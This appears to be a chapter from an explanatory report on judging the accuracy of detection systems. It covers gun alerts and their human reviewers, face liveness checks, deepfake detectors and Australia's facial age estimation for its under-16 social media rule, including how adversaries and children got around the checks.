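Human reviewers also make the opposite mistake and dismiss something real. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

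Part of the explanation is that people stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. They also need more evidence before reporting a target. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), by Wolfe and colleagues, found that people searching for rare targets missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms, while their ability to tell targets from other objects had not changed. This higher threshold for reporting a target is usually sensible when almost everything is harmless, but it is dangerous when a miss could kill someone.

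Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases they saw showed cancer, they missed 12%. Similarly, a human reviewer would miss fewer guns in a demonstration where every other person carries one than in ordinary use, where guns are rare.

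In Baltimore County, the share of alerts that required police was close to the share of images that contained a tool in the luggage experiment's rarest condition. The comparison is imperfect, because a reviewer of gun alerts does not have to search a cluttered picture, and Omnilert's notifications can include an enlarged image of the suspected weapon. Reviewers also know how serious a miss could be, so they may well do better than volunteers looking for tools. But they still have to decide whether a blurry object is a gun after seeing hundreds that were not.

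Telling people to be careful is unlikely to be enough, since several of Wolfe's attempts to change the volunteers' behaviour failed. A short burst of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback did work, and the volunteers kept to a better threshold afterwards, even when targets became rare again. Airports use a related method, inserting artificial images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. A school district could send its reviewers staged alerts, as long as nobody could forward one to the police by mistake.

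### Why people discount frequent false alarms

People may also miss a real alert because checking it means leaving other work. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested this in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995). Students worked on a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true.

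This is a poor strategy if people can't tell which alarms are true, because if one alarm is worth checking, usually all of them are. The experiment did not test alarms that are true less than 1% of the time, and a possible gun is harder to ignore than a laboratory alarm, so its figures don't apply directly to schools.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that hospital doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety warnings. Many of those warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate does not by itself show that doctors were careless.

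#### Trusting an alert too much

The principal at Kenwood made the opposite mistake, taking an alert seriously after better-informed colleagues had rejected it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues studied this kind of excessive trust in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

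A reviewer who sees a 90% score beside a blurry picture may be swayed in the same way. A buyer can reduce this risk by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's score. This would also show whether reviewers are judging independently or mostly agreeing with the software.

### What a human check adds and removes

People who screen alerts can make an otherwise unusable system usable, as suggested by the 96% of flagged objects that never reached Baltimore County's staff. But they can also dismiss a real gun, and nobody has reported whether any of the objects that Omnilert's monitoring removed were real guns.

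The arrangement of the checks matters as much as their number. In this invented example, the model flags 90% of visible guns and raises 1,000 false alarms. Each reviewer confirms 90% of the real guns they see and dismisses 95% of the false alarms:

| Arrangement | Visible guns that lead to a response | False alarms that lead to a response |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 90% | 1,000 |
| One reviewer | 81% | 50 |
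| Two reviewers, and both must confirm | 73% | 2 or 3 |
| Two reviewers, and either can confirm | 89% | 98 |

The figures hold only if reviewers make mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same blurry frame will often make the same mistake, so a second reviewer would probably change the results less than the table shows. Each review also takes time, which lowers r if the gun is real.

Baltimore County's official procedure was the third arrangement, because Omnilert's staff and then the county's safety staff had to confirm an alert before anyone called the police. In practice, it was closer to the fourth, since anyone who received the alert could call them. If each of 15 recipients independently had a 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert, the chance that at least one would act is 14% (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Sending alerts to fewer people would reduce that risk but also leave fewer people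 to notice if the official reviewers wrongly dismissed a real gun.

A district can keep the extra recipients and prevent a repeat of Kenwood if cancellations reach whoever sends the police. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. A dispatcher who checked at 7:17 p.m. would have seen that the reviewers had cancelled the alert 11 minutes earlier.

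## People who avoid or try to fool the system

Buyers often want a vision product to catch people who want it to fail, but most accuracy figures come from people who take no notice of the product or from volunteers who help it. Taki Allen, for example, was taking no notice of the software at Kenwood. The Antioch student may have been trying to evade it, if Omnilert is right that he kept his gun hidden until the shooting, although he could have been hiding it only from teachers.

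### Four kinds of people at a camera

In its vocabulary for biometric systems, ISO/IEC (2022) sorts people by what they want to happen at the camera. With one change of name, its categories suit most vision products:

| Kind of person | What they want | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | The system to capture them properly | A traveller who looks into the camera at a passport gate |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | A commuter who walks past a street camera while reading a phone |
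| Uncooperative | To stay out of the picture | A passer-by who dislikes face recognition and turns away |
| Adversarial | The system to give a wrong answer | A fraudster who shows the camera a picture of someone else's face |

ISO/IEC calls adversarial people "subversive" and treats subversion as separate from cooperation, so a person can be both subversive and cooperative. For example, a fraudster trying to open an account in another person's name will probably hold still and follow every instruction.

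ISO/IEC notes that software for detecting fakes cannot infer intent and may be unable to tell an attack from an honest user's mistake. A bank's count of rejected selfies therefore includes both fraudsters and customers who held the phone badly.

#### Why average accuracy says little about adversaries

People who avoid or try to fool a system are usually too rare to change its average accuracy much. Suppose a bank's system checks 10,000 selfies, ten of which are attacks, and wrongly rejects 1% of the genuine customers. Its accuracy is 99.0% if it stops all ten attacks and 98.9% if it stops none.

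Adversaries can also choose conditions in which the system performs poorly. The hypothetical gun detection product found 74% of guns at the school in winter but only 40% at dusk, so someone who knew this could come at dusk. The 74% average applies only to people who don't choose their time and place with the software in mind.

People who avoid or try to fool the system also learn from failures, and they can tell others what worked. Once a method is widely known, the detection rate may drop for everyone who uses it, even though the software and the scene have not changed.

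The US Department of Homeland Security measured a mild version of this problem in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which included a test of 16 systems that match a selfie to the photo on an identity document. Testers often estimate false match rates by comparing different people's faces, without considering whether one person would choose to impersonate the other. ISO/IEC warns that such comparisons do not accurately model real impostors.

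The median system's false match rate was 11 times as high when the impostor and the victim were demographically similar, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable rate for such pairs. Shufti's system, one of the better performers, made 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of demographically similar people, or one in 5,000, compared with an ordinary rate below one in 10,000. A fraudster who looked for a victim with a similar face, not just a similar age or background, might succeed even more often.

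### The Marines and the Squad X sensor

The best-known story about people outwitting a vision system comes from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Under its Squad X programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes a game in which eight Marines tried to reach a robot and touch it without being detected. All eight avoided detection, according to DARPA's Phil Root. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

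This was distribution shift, because the model had been trained on people walking and the Marines did something else. They caused the shift on purpose, unlike the snow in Ukraine that made Project Maven's models fail. They also probably knew more about the system than most attackers would, because they had spent a week helping to train it.

The story is an anecdote based on Root's recollection and does not provide a measured detection rate. The published accounts don't report how often the system detected Marines who walked normally on the day of the game. Several of the eight Marines worked in pairs, so there were fewer than eight separate tests. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023, and it is even less informative about current products.

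A buyer can learn more from the game's design than from its score. Six days of ordinary walking had not revealed the weakness, but a few people with a reason to win found it in a day. A realistic trial therefore needs some participants whose job is to fool the product.

### How testers measure resistance to fake faces

Banks and government agencies often check identity remotely by asking for a selfie. A fraudster may attempt what engineers call a presentation attack by showing the camera a printed photo, a screen or a mask. Software that looks for these fakes is passive if it judges a picture or video the user has already taken, and active if it asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

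The standard for testing this software, ISO/IEC 30107-3, uses two main rates, which Busch (2024) sets out in a presentation. The first is the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine, and the second is the share of genuine users that it rejects as attackers. If we treat fakes as the targets, these are the miss rate and the false alarm rate. A vendor has to report both, because software could get the first rate down to zero by rejecting everyone.

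The standard calculates the share of accepted attacks separately for each type of fake. This invented test shows why:

| Type of fake | Attempts | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Picture on a screen | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Mask | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| **All types** | **200** | **12** | **6%** |

A fraudster with a mask has a 50% chance of success, even though the overall success rate in the test is 6%. If the vendor added another 200 printed photos to the test and the software rejected them all, the overall rate would fall to 3%, but the mask would still work half the time.

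The 2023 edition of the standard added a measure that combines errors on attackers with errors on genuine users. A vendor, ID R&D, argues that the older pair of rates makes it hard to judge how a product will work in practice, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*. A single number makes products easier to rank, but a bank losing money to fraud or customers to wrongful rejections would still want to see the two rates separately.

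The ISO/IEC (2023) standard covers only attacks at the camera, not other attacks or the security of the whole system. For example, it doesn't cover an attacker who bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video directly into the software. A separate standard for such attacks, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), was still a draft in 2025. A good result in a test with masks and photos is therefore not evidence that a product resists injected video.

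### What Homeland Security's tests found

In RIVR's test of fake-face detection, few systems did well at both stopping attackers and letting genuine users through. Homeland Security set minimum standards for how rarely a system should accept an attack or reject a genuine user. Eight of the 12 passive systems met the standard for genuine users, but only one met the standard for attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Of the six active systems, three met the standard for attacks and two met it for genuine users.

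These were among the better results:

| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds of processing |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds in total |
| An unnamed active system | 0% | About 6% | Met the goal |

The unnamed system stopped every attack but missed the threshold for genuine users by one percentage point. If a bank had 10,000 genuine applicants, this system would wrongly reject about 600 of them, and Paravision's would wrongly reject fewer than 50. The better choice depends on how much a successful fraud costs and what happens to genuine applicants who are rejected.

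Homeland Security gave the systems code names, so the public mostly learns a vendor's result when the vendor announces it. Vendors with good results have a reason to announce them. A buyer can ask any vendor whether it took part and which code name its system had.

A product that gets a perfect score in one test may not get one in the next. Idemia announced that its software had caught every attack in an earlier Homeland Security test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. The 3.3% in the later test could be due to different attacks, a different software version or a different threshold.

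Results also vary with the class of attack. Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware, another vendor, said its active system blocked every attack in classes A and B and its passive system blocked every attack in class C. A buyer of either system needs its results for all three classes, because an attacker will choose whichever class gets through.

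An attacker can also choose which part of the identity check to attack, so even excellent fake-face detection is of limited use to a bank that accepts forged documents. RIVR tested seven systems for validating identity documents, and only one met the security target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

#### Genuine users in poor light

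Many users take their selfies in worse conditions than a test laboratory provides. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), who worked for Homeland Security and the contractor SAIC, tested how such conditions affect genuine users in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. They had 634 paid volunteers take pictures on three models of smartphone, then ran the pictures through passive systems from nine vendors.

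The vendors had set up their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. The researchers allowed 3%, and counted a system as passing only if it stayed below that on all three phones:

| How volunteers took the picture | Systems that passed, out of nine | Predicted rejection rate for a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff helping | 7 | 1.4% |
| Good lighting, with an app and no help | 4 | 2.8% |
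| Very dim lighting, with staff helping | 1 | 5.4% |

One system rejected almost nobody in office lighting, but in dim light it rejected 66% of volunteers on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung phone. A demonstration on the Samsung would have hidden most of the problem. The comparison between staff help and the app is less clear, because the colour and direction of the light also differed.

Howard and colleagues did not test any attacks, so their results don't show whether fakes are more likely to succeed in the dark. But wrongful rejections can weaken security if customers complain about them, because the easiest fix is to raise the threshold for calling a face fake, which also lets more fakes through.

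### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

A deepfake is an image, video or recording created or altered with AI to look or sound real. Researchers often evaluate deepfake detectors by their AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected material that had circulated in 2024, including 45 hours of video and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a free detection website. They compared how freely available detectors performed on this material and on the datasets in the detectors' original papers. These are three of the nine:

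| Detector | AUC in the original tests | AUC on circulated material |
|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 96% | 63% |
| AASIST (audio) | 100% | 43% |
| NPR (images) | 98% | 53% |

The paper reports that AUC fell by an average of 45% for images and 48% for audio. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so these drops left most of the detectors little better than guessing.

Commercial detectors did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22, and the best correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio recordings. When the best image detector called an image fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help decide which of the hardest recordings were fake.

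#### Whether the test was too hard

People often sent material to the detection website because they could not tell whether it was real. The collection therefore contains harder cases than an ordinary social media feed, where a detector would probably do better. But the selection of hard cases does not fully explain the detectors' poor results. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) generated more than 500,000 deepfake images themselves with recent methods, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%.

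Better training can recover much of the loss. When Chandra and colleagues retrained GenConViT on part of the circulated material and tested it on the rest, its AUC rose from 63% to 82%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) improved the training of a simple image detector and raised its accuracy on the same collection from 63% to 81%, about level with the best commercial detector. Poor tuning therefore caused some of the original gap. But all of this material dates from 2024, so the results don't show how well the retrained detectors would handle fakes from newer tools.

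#### Political deepfakes

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Purdue University, tested deepfake detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and genuine items that people had suspected were fake. It compared each detector with a rule that calls everything fake. Because most of the items were fake, this rule classified 86% of the images and 82% of the videos correctly. Only four of the nine commercial image tools were more accurate than the rule, and none of the three commercial video tools were. The best video tool was right 77% of the time.

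This comparison is a little unfair to the tools. The rule is useless to anyone who wants to know which items are real, and most of the tools ranked fakes above genuine items much better than chance. They might have beaten the rule with a better threshold, but a user who doesn't already know which items are fake has no easy way to find that threshold.

The most accurate image tool, from Reality Defender, was right 93.5% of the time. The published rates imply that it missed 11 of 199 fakes and wrongly flagged 4 of 32 genuine images, or 12.5%. At those rates, if only one image in 100 were fake, about 7% of the images it flagged would be fake. This is a rough estimate, since 32 images is a small sample and people had suspected all of them of being fake, but it shows that accuracy on a mostly fake collection is a poor guide for a newsroom whose pictures are mostly real.

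OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had a higher AUC on the videos (85%) than any of the three commercial video tools. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models like it benefit from searching the web. Searching could help with a fake that fact-checkers have already written about, but probably less with one that appeared an hour ago. The tests were run in September 2025, and newer models may do better.

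#### What these tests say about adversaries

Papers from 2026 still describe a large gap. The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a detector with an AUC of about 99% on controlled datasets but 80–81% on WildDeepfake, a collection of fakes from the internet. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that accuracy on circulated material is markedly lower than vendors claim in their marketing. Both papers summarise earlier tests, so they are weak evidence about the newest detectors.

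Detectors perform worse on circulated material mostly because of distribution shift. People make these fakes with newer tools than those behind the research datasets, and social media sites compress them. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician usually wants to fool voters and may never have thought about detectors. A person who set out to beat a particular detector, and could check the result before posting, would probably succeed more often. *VendorBench-100* cites studies in which deliberately altered images defeated detectors that otherwise performed well.

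### What repeated attempts do

Repeated tries help an attacker just as repeated takes help a vendor filming a demonstration. If a fake has a 10% chance of getting through on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Honest users benefit from retries as well, which is why most systems allow them. If the system wrongly rejects 10% of genuine users on each try, the number of tries has these effects:

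| Tries allowed | Genuine users who never get in | Attackers who get in at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 20 | Almost none | 88% |

Allowing three tries instead of one helps about 10% of genuine users, but allowing 20 instead of three helps hardly any and more than triples attackers' chances. Paravision's system accepted only 1.7% of attacks, but 20 independent tries would still give an attacker a 29% chance of being accepted.

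ISO/IEC distinguishes an attempt from a transaction, which may include several attempts. A product could accept a much larger share of attacks per transaction than per attempt, so a buyer should ask which of the two rates a vendor is quoting.

#### When the tries are not independent

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure can be lower or higher than 41%. Suppose the 10% means one type of fake in ten always works and the other nine never do. An attacker who picks one type and presents it five times still has a 10% chance, because the result is the same each time, while one who tries five different types has a 50% chance.

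An attacker who learns from each failure has an even higher chance of succeeding. If the chance per try rises from 10% to 15%, 20%, 25% and then 30%, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 68%.

The figures for genuine users are also correct only if the tries are independent. A genuine user who fails because the room is dark will probably fail again a few seconds later, so more than 0.1% of genuine users may fail all three tries. The system should tell them to find better light or offer another way to prove who they are.

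#### What a limit on retries can do

With a limit of three tries, the attacker has a 27% chance of getting in if the tries are independent. A limit also gives them fewer failures to learn from. But it applies to each account, device or identity document, for example, and an attacker may have several. Someone with 100 stolen identities and three tries on each would get into about 27 accounts on average. The limit caps the risk to each account but not the total number of frauds. To reduce that total, the bank has to notice that the tries are connected or make each one harder.

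A school can't limit attempts this way for people who walk past a camera, because a gun that the software misses leaves no record. The risk of arrest if staff find the gun discourages repeated tries, whereas a fraudster at home may lose a minute when the software rejects a fake. The 41% figure is therefore more relevant to online checks than to school entrances.

### Are most offenders too careless for this to matter?

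Vendors and buyers can reply that most offenders are not like the Marines. A teenager who brings a knife to school has probably not studied the scanner, and a product that finds most of the weapons that careless people carry may be well worth having. Many of the guns that Evolv's customers find belong to people who carry them legally and may not have tried to hide them.

The reply is reasonable, but records of people who were caught can't show how many offenders are careless, because careful offenders are likely to be caught less often. Suppose 100 people try to bring in a weapon. Eighty are careless, and the scanner detects 90% of them. The other 20 try to avoid or fool the scanner, and it detects 20% of them. Staff catch 72 careless people and four of the others, so about 95% of those caught are careless. Of the 24 who get through, two-thirds tried to avoid or fool the scanner.

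The scanner has prevented about three-quarters of the harm if all 100 people are equally dangerous, but much less if most of the danger comes from a few who plan carefully.

#### Deterrence

Visible screening may also persuade some people to leave their weapons at home. If half of the careless people in the example did so, staff would catch 40 of the remaining 60 people with weapons, and 20 would get through instead of 24. The detection rate would fall from 76% to 67%, even though fewer weapons would enter the building. A buyer who looked only at the detection rate would think the scanner had become worse.

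Deterrence is therefore a real benefit that accuracy tests don't measure. The Utah school district claimed this benefit, but it is hard to prove from the number of weapons that staff find. Comparing similar schools with and without scanners would give better evidence, provided the measure doesn't depend on the scanners. Reports of weapons inside the buildings are one such measure.

Deterrence depends on how well people believe a product works. A scanner that missed half of all knives could deter as many students as a perfect one, at least until students learned how often it failed. A guard at a table might also deter them for less money. Deterrence is therefore an argument for visible screening, but not necessarily for a particular product or its price. The argument is also weaker for attackers who expect to die, as the Antioch student may have, because the threat of arrest afterwards means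 little to them.

The claim that offenders are unsophisticated is weakest online, where one skilled person can share a working method with thousands who could not have found it themselves. For example, few children trying to get past an age check are experts, but many can retry at home and tell their friends what worked.

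## Age checks in Australia before and after adoption

Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. A few months earlier, a government-commissioned trial had concluded that age checks could work in the country. Australia has both a public trial from before adoption and official surveys from after it, which buyers rarely get.

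Among parents whose children had Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok accounts before the rule, about seven in ten said in early 2026 that the children still had them, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. In many cases the platform had never asked the child to prove their age, so the figure is not a failure rate for the age-check software.

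### How software estimates age from a face

Facial age estimation predicts a person's age from a photo or video frame without trying to identify them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*). A model trained on faces of known age estimates an age, such as 16.8, and the platform compares it with the age limit. Some error is unavoidable because two people born on the same day can look years apart in age.

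The US standards agency NIST runs a continuing evaluation of age-estimation algorithms, open to any developer. Its main measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction. The best algorithm in NIST's 2014 study had an error of 4.3 years. Rijo gives a recent NIST figure of 3.08 years.

The photographs in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) include visa, border crossing and police pictures. These are rather different from a bedroom selfie taken by a 15-year-old who is trying to look older.

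#### A 15-year-old at a limit of 16

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. A mean error of 3.08 years then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 years. A child who turned 15 today passes if the estimate is at least one year too high, which happens about 40% of the time. The last column shows an imaginary product with a third of the error:

| True age (birthday today) | Passes as 16 or over, mean error 3.08 years | Passes as 16 or over, mean error 1 year |
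|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | Almost never |
| 13 | 22% | 1% |
| 15 | 40% | 21% |
| 17 | 60% | 79% |
| 20 | 85% | Over 99% |

The better product makes almost no mistakes about 13-year-olds, but it passes one in five 15-year-olds and refuses one in five 17-year-olds. A two-year error can change the result for a 15-year-old but not for a 35-year-old. These percentages are only a rough guide, because real algorithms may tend to guess too old or too young, and their errors may be larger at some ages than others.

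A platform can let fewer children through by raising the threshold. In NIST's "Challenge 25" test, only people with an estimated age above 25 pass. The lowest error rate in May 2026 was 1.7%, for an algorithm from Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. When an underage person passes, NIST calls the result a false positive, though it is a miss for a platform trying to find underage users.

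A high threshold suits a limit of 16 less well, because many legitimate users are only a little older than that. In the example with an error of 3.08 years, passing only people who look 19 or over would cut the pass rate for people who have just turned 15 from 40% to 15%. But it would also send 78% of people who have just turned 16 and 40% of those who have just turned 20 to another check.

The best algorithm for one buyer may not be the best for another. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, notes that NIST's rankings change with the ages, demographic groups, image resolution and threshold the buyer cares about. In one round of results, Yoti's algorithm had the lowest mean error for ages 13 to 16, while Idemia's led on a false positive measure (Biometric Update, *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*).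 A social media platform would want results for teenagers with backgrounds similar to its users', at the threshold it plans to use.

### What the trial tested and found

The UK-based Age Check Certification Scheme led the Australian trial, which involved more than 1,000 school students and hundreds of adults, according to The Express Tribune. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Some technologies checked documents, while others estimated age from a face or hand movements, or inferred it from information a company already held. The trial included field trials in schools and assessed how ready each technology was for use.

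The main finding, the first of 12 key findings in the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A*, was that age assurance "can be done in Australia". *Part A* describes the systems as capable of being private, robust and effective. *Part D*, which covers age estimation, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that companies already use the method. These findings concern what is possible. The organisers described the trial as neutral on policy and did not tie it to a particular law.

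#### Errors near the limit and between groups

The final report acknowledged the difficulty near the age limit and described a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation*. It suggested sending people in that zone to a second check, such as an identity document or a parent's consent.

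According to the blog EFTM (2025), one of the trial's graphs shows an average error of 2.74 years for children aged 13 to 15. If that reading is right, the bell-curve calculation gives a child who has just turned 15 a nearly 40% chance of passing as 16, about the same as with the NIST figure.

In a preliminary re-analysis of the trial's data, the Free Speech Union, an Australian advocacy group, argued that none of the systems met real-world requirements, and that the trial had recommended one that would treat more than 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16. With random errors of the size in the example above, the system would have to overestimate 10-year-olds' ages by about five years on average to produce that figure. Such a bias would be a serious defect in that product, but it wouldn't show that the others were as bad.

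The group also claimed that the technology failed for First Nations people, and that the trial had no evidence about disabled people and had not followed Australia's national statement on research ethics. The evidence on ethnic groups is disputed. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trials statement on bias called into question in data analysis* quotes a statement defending the trial's testing as important, but accepting that the tools need further training for ages 13 to 15 and for the range of ethnicities in Australia.

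#### Circumvention

The more consequential gap was probably the trial's lack of testing for real-life circumvention, including false birthdates. Some of the trial's advisers told Reuters that they had warned about this throughout (Kaye, 2026). Colm Gannon, who heads the Australian arm of a charity for missing and exploited children, said the advisers "kept on being told" that circumvention was not part of the trial.

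A software trial can reasonably leave out lies children tell about their age before the software runs, but a government that wants to know how many children will lose their accounts needs an estimate of how many will lie.

### What happened to children's accounts

Platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 others by early March. One child may have several accounts, some of them long abandoned, so these totals can't show what share of children lost access.

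Two eSafety surveys come closer to answering that. The later one appears in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation designed with Stanford University's Social Media Lab:

| Who answered | When | Children with an account before the rule | Children with an account after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | January–February 2026 | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| 803 children aged 10 to 15 | March–April 2026 | 52.4% | 42.1% |

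Parents reported a fall of 18 percentage points, while children reported a fall of only 10. The different ages and dates may explain some of the gap, but parents may also have known less about their children's use. Among children who had recently used social media, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23% before the rule to 33% three months after it began. The children's answers are probably more accurate, although some children may not want to admit to having a forbidden account.

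The evaluation also found that 81.5% of children still used the platforms, down from 85.9%. News reports often gave this bleaker figure, but it makes the age checks look worse than they were, because the law covers accounts and anyone can watch YouTube without one.

### Why children kept their accounts

The evaluation asked the 357 children who still had an account to explain why. They could give more than one reason:

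| Reason | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get around the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5% |
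| They used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7.4% |

#### Platforms that never applied a check

The two most common reasons mostly describe the same failure, since a false birthdate is most likely to work when nobody checks it. These accounts should not count against the software's accuracy, because it never examined the children's faces.

eSafety's own inquiries support the children's answers. Most platforms did not apply an outside age check at sign-up or soon after it. Some had chosen not to use age inference, which looks for signs of a child in an account's activity, and some of the models in use appeared to need months to flag an account with confidence. A few platforms blocked a child who entered an underage birthdate for only a matter of hours, so the child could come back the next day with a different one.

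After the rule began, KJR, the firm that carried out the testing for the 2025 trial, checked the sign-up process. Its testers opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten restricted platforms and gave the user's age as 16. By July 2026, none of the nine had asked for proof of age for any of these accounts. The tenth platform, the Australian streaming service Kick, would not create an account without proof. All the platforms turned away users who said they were under 16.

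According to Kaye, Meta objected that the regulator's guidance calls for formal checks when an account's behaviour suggests that the user is a child, and that the dummy accounts may not have behaved that way. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of age inference. Some of the accounts received advertisements for youth banking products, which Andrew Hammond of KJR took as a sign that the platforms had registered the users' approximate age. But advertisers can target 16-year-olds, who are allowed to have accounts.

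The experiment is much more convincing as a test of sign-up. If the nine platforms had checked one in ten such accounts at random, the chance of seeing no checks in 50 would have been about 0.5%. KJR might prefer to blame the platforms rather than the technology it had tested, but eSafety reached the same conclusion from other evidence. The experiment did not measure how accurately the software would have judged a face.

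#### Wrong estimates

About 65 of the 357 children (18.2%) said that a check had got their age wrong. eSafety can't calculate the software's miss rate from this figure, because that requires the number of under-16s the software examined, including those it correctly stopped.

Some of the wrong estimates resulted from a platform's decision about whom to check. At least one platform contacted users who had given an age under 16 and invited them to take an age check if that age was wrong. According to eSafety, the platform wanted to avoid shutting out older users who had entered the wrong birthdate.

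Suppose 1,000 users who declared an age of 14 or 15 accept such an invitation, and 950 of them told the truth. At the error rate in the earlier example, the software would pass about 380 of the 950. If the other 50 are really 17, it would pass about 30 of those. The platform would wrongly keep nearly 13 children for every older user it rightly kept. A declared age of 14 was better evidence than the estimate that replaced it, because children had little reason to claim to be younger than they were.

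eSafety also saw no widespread problem of platforms shutting out people aged 16 or over. That might seem to show that the software was accurate, but it is also what one would expect if the platforms checked few people. If they had used face estimates alone to check every 17-year-old, the example suggests that up to 40% would have failed.

#### Repeated and deceptive attempts

Some platforms allowed ten or more tries at the same check, although age-check providers generally recommend no more than five. One app allowed 24 a day, according to *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban* (Rintoul). More tries help a child pass, as they help a fraudster, if the estimate changes between tries. NIST publishes figures on how much estimates vary between frames of the same video, which a platform could use to set its limit.

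Retries are a problem partly because the software can wrongly pass a child, and partly because of how many attempts the platform is configured to allow.

A platform could also repeat a mistake by running the same check again after a parent reports a child. If a 15-year-old looks 18, a second face estimate will probably be wrong in the same way as the first. eSafety therefore expects platforms to use a stronger method, such as checking bank records or an identity document, when they have reason to doubt a result.

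In other cases the age estimate was correct, but the face belonged to someone other than the account holder. *Australia banned under-16s from social media* (Swan and Gossling, 2026) reports that a 14-year-old from the Gold Coast lost his Snapchat account and got it back within seconds by asking his mother to scan her face. A more accurate age estimator would have passed her too. To stop this, a platform would also have to check that the person in front of the camera is the account's usual user.

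#### How much better software would have helped

An invented example shows how the causes combine. Take 1,000 children with accounts who have just turned 15, and another 1,000 who have just turned 13. None of them cheats, each has one try, and the software has the 3.08-year error from before:

| Arrangement | 15-year-olds who keep their accounts | 13-year-olds who keep their accounts |
|---|---|---|
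| The platform checks half of them | 700 | 610 |
| The platform checks half, with perfect software | 500 | 500 |
| The platform checks all of them | 400 | 220 |
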